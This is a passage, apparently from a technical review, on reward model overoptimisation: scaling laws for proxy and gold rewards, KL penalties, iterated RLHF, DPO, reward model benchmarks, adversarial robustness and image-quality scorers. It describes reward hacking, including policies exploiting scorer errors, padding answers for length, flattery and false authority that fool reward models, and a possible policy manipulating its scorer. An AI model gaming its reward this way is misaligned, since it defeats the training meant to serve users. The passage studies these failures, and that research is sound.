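With the policy and the amount of data fixed, the gold score peaked higher and later for larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy size with the same a, varying only b. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters lowered b by roughly the same amount. The largest proxy was only half the size of the gold model, so the experiment didn't test a proxy as capable as the model it imitates.

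More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed less regular trends. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law for this dependence on the number of comparisons. In Gao's experiment, proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster. The researchers noted that the similar threshold across sizes contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and might be peculiar to their setup.

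Training proxies on more comparisons improved the gold reward, but repeating the same comparisons did not. The researchers trained some proxies on 2,000 comparisons once, some on the same 2,000 four times, and some on 8,000 different comparisons once. The average test losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, where guessing gives 0.693.

Gao's team also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data had produced that loss. Their evidence was weak, and a newer experiment suggests otherwise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold verdicts, and smaller judges learned to predict them. The researchers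 saved one smaller judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs of ordinary stories produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent, so this accuracy was a poor way to choose between them.

### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy's mistakes any sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. The result held with both a small and a large proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

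Raychev and colleagues found mixed results. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, their 8-billion-parameter policy reached its gold peak after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about 320 steps, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. When the judge gave its verdict immediately, larger policies did better. The early peak doesn't directly contradict Gao's finding, because steps don't measure KL divergence, and a policy that learns faster may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. But it does mean that a training schedule that suits a small policy may be too long for a large one.

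### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths and found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping training early would have done. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

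If the penalty works like early stopping, it can help only when training would otherwise go past the peak. For policies still short of the peak, it only reduces the improvement. This fits the story-writing experiment, where Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the term that ties the policy to its starting point. The peak gold rating was 357 Elo points with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest. Even with the weakest setting, the estimated KL divergence at the peak was below 1 nat.

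### Collecting new labels during training

Developers can also pause training, collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

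gold reward = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The new labels add b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the earlier example with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a single round that stops at its peak reaches a gold reward of about 2.2. Covering the same distance in four rounds would reach about 5.3. The predicted gain grows without limit as k increases, so the formula must fail at some point, and the researchers expected this to happen when the rounds became too short. The formula also predicts no improvement in the part of the proxy's error that comes from noise.

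In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxies. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. The most successful approach kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted from the original policy each time. Its later rounds avoided the collapse, but the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

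Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what Gao's formula assumes, worked worst. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. The formula concerns short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each, so this is not a clean test of it. The result does suggest that new labels come too late once the policy is well past its peak.

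### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on preference pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the fact that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β). Reversing this relation gives a score for any output, up to a constant that cancels:

score = β × log(new probability / original probability)

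DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy's probabilities until the chosen outputs score higher than the rejected ones. The policy is in effect its own reward model, so there is no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy may still exploit errors in its own implicit reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall. They trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon's human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs were at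 their best after training on only a quarter of the data.

Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning law. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

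Policy size mattered more here than in Gao's comparison. The smallest policy showed overoptimisation almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. This fits Gao's results, because a larger policy in these methods is also a larger reward model, and Gao's larger proxy reward models were also more robust. Smaller policies also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

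The cause is again that the data leave too much undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which one person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. If the original policy gave the first two equal probability, the DPO loss requires only that the new policy also gives them equal probability. The new policy could give them 50 per cent each, or 1 per cent each and the unseen answer 98 per cent. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the pair fell.

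### Would human judges see the same curve?

Gao's gold model and proxies used the same architecture, and the researchers warned that similarities between reward models might make the results unrepresentative. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained reward models on preferences collected from 16 crowdworkers, then optimised a language model with 7 billion parameters using PPO, best-of-n and training on best-of-n outputs. Human judges compared its outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. As the proxy reward increased, the optimised model's win rate rose and then fell.

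The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated annotators. Quality declined again with a varied group of 13, whose training labels had random errors added. It did not decline with a single GPT-4 annotator, although that annotator agreed with people more often than the noisy group did. With the GPT-4 annotator, the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than the PPO policy, whereas human judges preferred PPO. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels make reward models trained on human labels easier to overoptimise. A held-out human label differed from the majority of three others 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4.

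Inconsistent labels can't be the only reason quality falls, since Gao's labels were perfectly consistent and the gold reward still fell. But inconsistency could make quality peak earlier, and curves measured with a consistent artificial judge would then understate the risk of heavy optimisation.

Choi and colleagues tested their two-term formula on repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated its coefficients on 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, the average gain at 0.1 nats was 0.215 rating points, and the average prediction error was 0.017. Leaving out the second term increased the error to 0.031. These results support the initial shape of the curve but not the peak, because they cover so little optimisation that even best-of-2 usually exceeds it. Choi and colleagues also reweighted existing texts and did not train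 a new policy.

Gao's experiments also used only one kind of task, answering written instructions, although some results with WebGPT looked similar. For images, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to choose the best of n pictures. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32. On hard prompts, it rose until about n = 120 and then levelled off. Only the prompts involving new objects showed a clear peak, at n = 20, and their accuracy had dropped by 0.6 points at n = 32. These searches correspond to at most about 4 nats, which is mild optimisation compared with what reinforcement learning can apply.

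The smooth curves may also not extend to policies that can manipulate their scorer, which Gao's team thought might break the trends abruptly.

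## Do larger language reward models stop failing?

Larger reward models usually predict people's choices between ordinary answers more accurately, and developers can usually optimise a policy further against them before quality falls. They can still have errors that a policy can exploit. For example, a reward model could rank 99 of 100 ordinary pairs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad answer outside those pairs.

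### Accuracy on ordinary answers

Benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy by checking whether it scores good answers above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

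The researchers also trained their own reward models. On the same data, one built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 72.8, and one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1. Reward models built on Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 68.2 and 72.2 at the same two sizes. In both families, the larger model had nearly nine times as many parameters and scored three or four points higher.

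Training data mattered about as much as model size. The smaller Tulu reward model scored 63.5 with one dataset, 66.7 with another and 68.2 with both. Larger models were also not better at everything. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, the larger Llama reward model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

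Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models from different base models on the same 26 million preference pairs. The four built on Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 over seven benchmarks. Each increase in size added less than the one before. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, so switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at that size added more than going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within Qwen3. The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8, less than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

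Most of this improvement came from better data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. People carefully checked a small set, which the researchers used to find pairs that their current reward model got wrong. Language models then relabelled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers automatically filtered tens of millions more pairs by checking whether their labels agreed with the trained reward models.

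In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model, whereas adding filtered pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 well-chosen pairs outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Human labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, a search engine and other tools.

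### Where size helps and where it does not

Averages hide large differences between kinds of judgement. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as preferences. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

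- **Planted faults**, such as factual errors or fluent answers to a different question. The loss fell steadily with more data at every size.
- **Checkable answers**, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently with more data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.
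- **Subjective preferences**, from people or from GPT-4. More data brought no improvement at any size, and the largest model did no better than the middle one.

The lack of progress on subjective preferences is a problem because reward models are supposed to predict them. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is the reason, since their larger models gave less weight to length and formatting while some of the test labels favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model beat the mid-sized one on two of the three subjective test sets, but more training data still did not help.

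The change in style is useful in itself because policies exploit length. Early in training, one model was right on 82 per cent of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Further training raised accuracy on the second group without lowering it on the first. Larger models also relied less on length. But length still correlated more strongly with the models' choices than with the human votes, so a policy could still raise its score by padding its answers.

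### How much more optimisation can a better reward model take?

In Gao's experiment, larger proxies and more comparisons both led to a higher gold reward, but the effect of data followed no clear formula. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

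√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is much larger, more optimisation cannot help without more comparisons, and the reverse holds if K is much smaller.

The formula comes from a simple theoretical model. There are many possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer has to choose without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A policy then uses the results to pick a relevant answer, and its gain is the amount by which its picks beat the average answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that

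gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One part of the proof deals with K. The starting policy picks answers without regard to their rewards, so its average gain is zero. A general inequality about KL divergence shows that a policy within K nats of it can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Under a normal distribution, very good answers are very rare, and making a rare answer common uses up a lot of divergence.

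The other part deals with M, the number of comparisons, which can involve at most 2M different answers. There is no information about the rest, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a policy that always found the best of them would gain little from having more options. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9.

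Aouad and colleagues also give a method that gets close to the upper limit. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which needs no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. When both budgets are large, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The method also works if the labels contain random errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

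### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to real users' prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each proxy to choose the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

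The curve a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99. Randomly reversing a third of the labels lowered R² to about 0.95 or 0.96. The fits were almost as good when the researchers replaced best-of-n by reweighting the same answers by exp(score/β), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in M had an R² of only 0.57, and one in √M had 0.80. But a linear fit in log M did about as well as one in √(log M), so the evidence supports very slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

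Because growth is so slow, each further improvement takes far more data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data multiplies it by only 1.4. The measured gain may rise by a different factor, because the fitted curve also includes the constant a. Adding the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as the 300,000. If gain grew with log M instead, 150 million would be enough. The amount of optimisation worth using does grow with log M, so the first 500-fold increase in data raises it by about 6 nats.

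In this experiment, the number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts, in which case collecting more comparisons for the same prompts would help less.

The theory from Aouad and colleagues does not describe the fall after the peak. The expression √min(log M, K) levels off once K passes log M, and never decreases. In their construction, the proxy is the exact expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy cannot lower the gold reward on average, whereas optimising a real reward model can. They plotted whole best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes but fitted the formula only to the peaks. They located these peaks using the gold model, which a developer does not have. They leave tests with human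 preferences and with trained policies to future work.

The formula also does not contain the size of the reward model. Within the theoretical model, no network can exceed the limit, however large it is, because the proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons. But the proof assumes that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about good writing and correct reasoning, and it can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. The answers in the experiment were all new, so the theory, taken literally, would allow no gain on them. All the gain that the researchers measured must therefore come from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p. A larger reward model may generalise better and so get more from the same comparisons.

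Wang, Lin and colleagues used their 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, which is about 4.5 nats of optimisation. The larger model's picks did clearly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. On AlpacaEval, which is also judged by a language model, the two models' picks were hard to tell apart until the researchers corrected for answer length. More training data helped on Arena Hard up to about 10 million pairs, but on AlpacaEval the larger model did best after 600,000. These results support using a larger reward model for moderate optimisation, but they do not show how much optimisation it would take for quality to peak.

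### Do benchmark scores predict results after optimisation?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, but earlier evidence for doing so was mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

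Malik and colleagues found that the answer depends on the method of optimisation. When they used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, the correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. When they trained a Tulu 3 policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models, a high benchmark score did not guarantee good performance. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the reward models, all with 8 billion parameters. Its last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

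| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 3, two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, one dataset, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 3, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama reward model had the highest benchmark score and the best result with best-of-16, yet PPO against it barely improved the policy. Reward models from the policy's own family that had trained on similar prompts led to nearly the same result across benchmark scores from about 50 to 69. Very inaccurate reward models did damage, so accuracy is necessary up to a point. Beyond that point, it mattered more that the reward model and the policy came from the same family and had similar training prompts. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version from each set of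 PPO runs, so their results do not show how far quality would fall with longer training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy and best-of-n selection depend only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores, because it makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If a policy's likely outputs all have almost the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the scores are in perfect order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

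To test this, the researchers squeezed a gold reward model's scores together without changing their order, which left it perfectly accurate but with a low variance. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly when trained on this model than when trained on learned reward models that ranked only about 64 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answers correctly. All the scores had been put on a common scale, so different units don't explain the gap. Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies produce different answers. This may be why a reward model that suits one policy can be a poor choice for another.

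High reward variance does not protect against overoptimisation. One public reward model in the experiments had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match. Less accurate reward models could also produce faster improvement early in training, followed by an earlier plateau or a fall. Accurate reward models generally reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

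A reward model's benchmark score also depends on which answers the benchmark contains. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from language models other than the policy it was meant to train. It ranked 76 per cent of such answers correctly, but only 59 per cent of the policy's. A second reward model, trained only on the policy's answers, ranked 63 per cent of the other models' answers correctly and 66 per cent of the policy's. A benchmark made of other models' answers would favour the first, but reward models with high accuracy on those answers and lower accuracy on the policy's were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

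### Errors that remain

Researchers can look for exploitable errors directly by writing answers designed to fool a reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this in RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is good and the other contains a deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include false claims of authority, missing steps in an argument, flattery of the user and the removal of necessary warnings.

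About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers prepared the good answers, a language model rewrote each to introduce a flaw, and law students checked the results. The flawed versions are almost exactly as long as the originals, so a reward model cannot choose correctly by length alone. The rest of the pairs come from an existing test of general questions.

The researchers tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table shows how often each model failed to score the good answer higher, both on average and for the kind of flaw it handled worst.

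| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Average failure rate | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 | 32.5% | 66.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 | 30.0% | 54.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 25.9% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 | 17.2% | 34.3% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 29.0% | 56.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.9% | 39.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 | 28.2% | 60.0% |
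| InternLM2-reward | 20 | 20.1% | 38.6% |

Size explains only part of the variation. The largest model failed more often on average than one with 3 billion parameters. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger of the two models failed a third less often. It did better on ten kinds of flaw but worse on two of the three involving false or unsupported authority. On one of those two, it failed 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the smaller model. Even the most reliable model in the table failed on about one pair in six.

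A failure on one of these pairs shows that the reward model makes an error, but not that a policy trained against it would exploit that error. A low failure rate does not prove safety either, because reinforcement learning can make even a very rare bad answer common.

A harder test is to search deliberately for inputs that make a model fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the safety research group FAR.AI, did this with language models of between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used classifiers, which assign a label to a text, rather than reward models. The main attack added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text and used the model's gradients to change them until the classifier gave the wrong label. A text policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has no access to its reward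 model's gradients, so this attack is closer to a worst case than to normal training.

Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In tests on recognising positive film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller. Two tasks were closest to reward modelling because they used human preference comparisons. On these, larger Qwen models resisted attack somewhat better when judging harmlessness, but not clearly better when judging helpfulness.

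The researchers then used adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. At every model size, doubling the computing power of both attack and defence favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

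Larger models were also better at resisting slightly different attacks. After training on attacks that added tokens to the end of a text, they resisted most attacks that added them 90 per cent of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the researchers moved the tokens to the beginning, however, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

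## What do image-quality scorers measure, and what do they miss?

An image-quality scorer should measure both whether a picture matches its prompt and whether people would find it attractive. Widely used scorers often fail to measure the match correctly, and training a capable base model on human preferences can make it worse at this.

### How the main scorers work

The LAION aesthetic predictor, from 2022, scores a picture without using the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a picture and a caption that match. A small network then takes CLIP's numbers for the picture and predicts how people would rate it from 1 to 10.

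*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of LAION's image-quality predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, trained it on three sets of ratings. The largest contains 255,530 photographs from an online competition, with about 210 votes each. The other two contain 146,372 AI-generated pictures and 26,730 images from the web, mostly with a single rating each. LAION used the predictor to select training images, and the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from them.

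ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 followed in 2023. All three score a picture against its prompt and were trained on preference pairs. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues took prompts and pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and the pictures generated from them. Annotators rated each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt. The scorer is built on BLIP, in which the network that reads the prompt can also use information from the picture. It overfitted quickly, so the researchers kept 70 per cent of its layers fixed during training.

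PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted versions of CLIP. PickScore's data come from a web app whose anonymous users typed a prompt and chose the picture they liked better. For HPSv2, annotators ranked groups of pictures and gave image quality priority over how well the pictures matched the prompt, according to Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues in *Bias at the End of the Score*.

HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is built on a much larger base, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its data include pictures from 16 generators, photographs from the internet and choices by Midjourney users. It predicts a mean score and a spread for each picture. To account for uncertain labels, the loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both pictures. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four test sets compared with the ordinary loss.

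| Scorer | Year | Base model | Human judgements | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 2022 | CLIP | Ratings of 428,632 images | Competition voters, AI enthusiasts |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | Trained annotators |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 584,000 pairs | Users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 798,000 pairs | Annotators |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million pairs | Annotators, Midjourney users |

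### How well do they predict people's choices?

Ma and colleagues measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture people preferred. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Scorer | ImageReward's pairs | HPSv2's pairs | PickScore's pairs | HPSv3's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| LAION predictor | 57.4% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 59.9% |
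| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 76.9% |

On ImageReward's pairs, no scorer in the table beats ImageReward by as much as two percentage points, not even HPSv3, which had more than eight times as many preference pairs and a far larger base model. MPS, a CLIP-based scorer, did slightly better than HPSv3, at 67.5 per cent. More data of the original kind had also helped only a little, raising ImageReward's accuracy from 63.1 to 65.1 per cent when Xu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000.

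The scorers may be close to the highest accuracy possible, given how often people disagree. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two of ImageReward's annotators agreed 65.3 per cent of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2 per cent.

Agreement between people does not fix the limit exactly. Suppose a share q of people prefers the first picture in a pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

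q² + (1 − q)²

An ideal scorer always gives the higher score to the image most people prefer, so it matches a random person as often as that person is in the majority. If every pair split people in the same proportion, 65.3 per cent agreement between two people would mean a majority of about 78 per cent, and the ideal scorer would be right that often. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right only 65.3 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 66.8 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible or 11 points below it. The true limit on this test set may be somewhat higher than these figures, because Xu and colleagues took its prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

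The table also shows that much of preference has nothing to do with the prompt. The LAION predictor never receives the prompt, yet it picked the preferred picture in 76.8 per cent of HPSv2's pairs, more often than ImageReward. CLIP, which measures only how well picture and text match, picked it in 65.1 per cent of those pairs and did no better than guessing on HPSv3's. A scorer can do well on such data by learning what attractive pictures look like, even if the prompt has little effect on its scores.

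### One picture, two prompts

Su and colleagues tested whether scorers detect a mismatch between a picture and its description. They kept the picture fixed and checked whether the scorer gave a correct description a higher score than an incorrect one. For a photograph of a cup above a plate, the incorrect description might say the cup is below the plate. Comparing two generated pictures would not isolate the match with the prompt, since they usually differ in style and quality as well as content.

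They built the pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. Some tests cover the positions of objects and others cover their number. The rest use captions that rearrange the same things, or that add, replace or swap a detail. The table gives the average over all eight tests and the results for three of them. Guessing would again give 50 per cent.

| Scorer | Average of eight tests | Object positions | Counting | Added details |
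|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.2% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 89.9% |
| ImageReward | 68.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 96.1% |
| PickScore | 63.8% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 81.6% |
| HPSv2 | 66.3% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 91.9% |
| HPSv3 | 76.5% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 89.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 98.3% |

The older scorers were almost useless for judging where objects are, such as whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle as the prompt asked. They were also close to chance on one of the two counting tests, but did better on the other, where HPSv2 reached 79.9 per cent. They were good at detecting when an object in the caption was missing from the picture.

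HPSv3 did much better on positions but was worse than every older scorer at detecting added details. Its base model was not the cause. Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scorer without any preference training. They asked it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. It averaged 89.4 per cent, 12.9 points more than HPSv3, but predicted only 56.6 per cent of people's choices on ImageReward's pairs. Preference training had therefore made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at detecting these errors.

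Su and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base of HPSv3, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. If the earlier model was weaker on these tests, preference training lowered the score by less than 12.9 points. Scores also fell for other models. When Su and colleagues themselves trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's pairs, its average fell from 85.4 to 78.4 per cent. Another small model, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1 to 69.4 per cent. PickScore and HPSv2 also score lower than plain CLIP, which is consistent with a loss from preference training.

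### Why ordinary pairs teach shortcuts

Any scorer's output for a picture x and a prompt c can be split into two parts:

score(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the picture's average score over many prompts, which reflects its general attractiveness to the scorer, and m(x, c) is what remains, the part that depends on how picture and prompt fit together. An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two pictures, so the gap that enters the Bradley-Terry loss is

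[a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

Training can widen the gap between an image-quality scorer's ratings and human preference. If the preferred pictures in the training data are also sharper and better lit, the scorer can learn to reward sharpness and lighting without learning to count objects or tell left from right.

Once the scorer has learned such a shortcut, it learns little else from the same pair. If attractiveness alone puts the preferred picture 3 points ahead, the scorer gives the other picture a probability of under 5 per cent, and further training on the pair hardly changes the scorer. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, which may be why HPSv3's large dataset did not preserve its base model's abilities.

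Su and colleagues first tried to protect those abilities without changing the data. They trained fewer layers, or allowed only small, restricted changes to the weights. This preserved slightly more visual understanding but reduced accuracy on preferences. Averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original improved neither. Training the probability of "Yes" directly, instead of adding a new output for the score, kept most of the visual understanding but lowered accuracy on preferences by about 2 points.

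Their solution, called CrossPairs, is to train on pairs that share a picture and differ in the prompt. The general attractiveness of the picture then cancels, and only the match with the prompt remains:

m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

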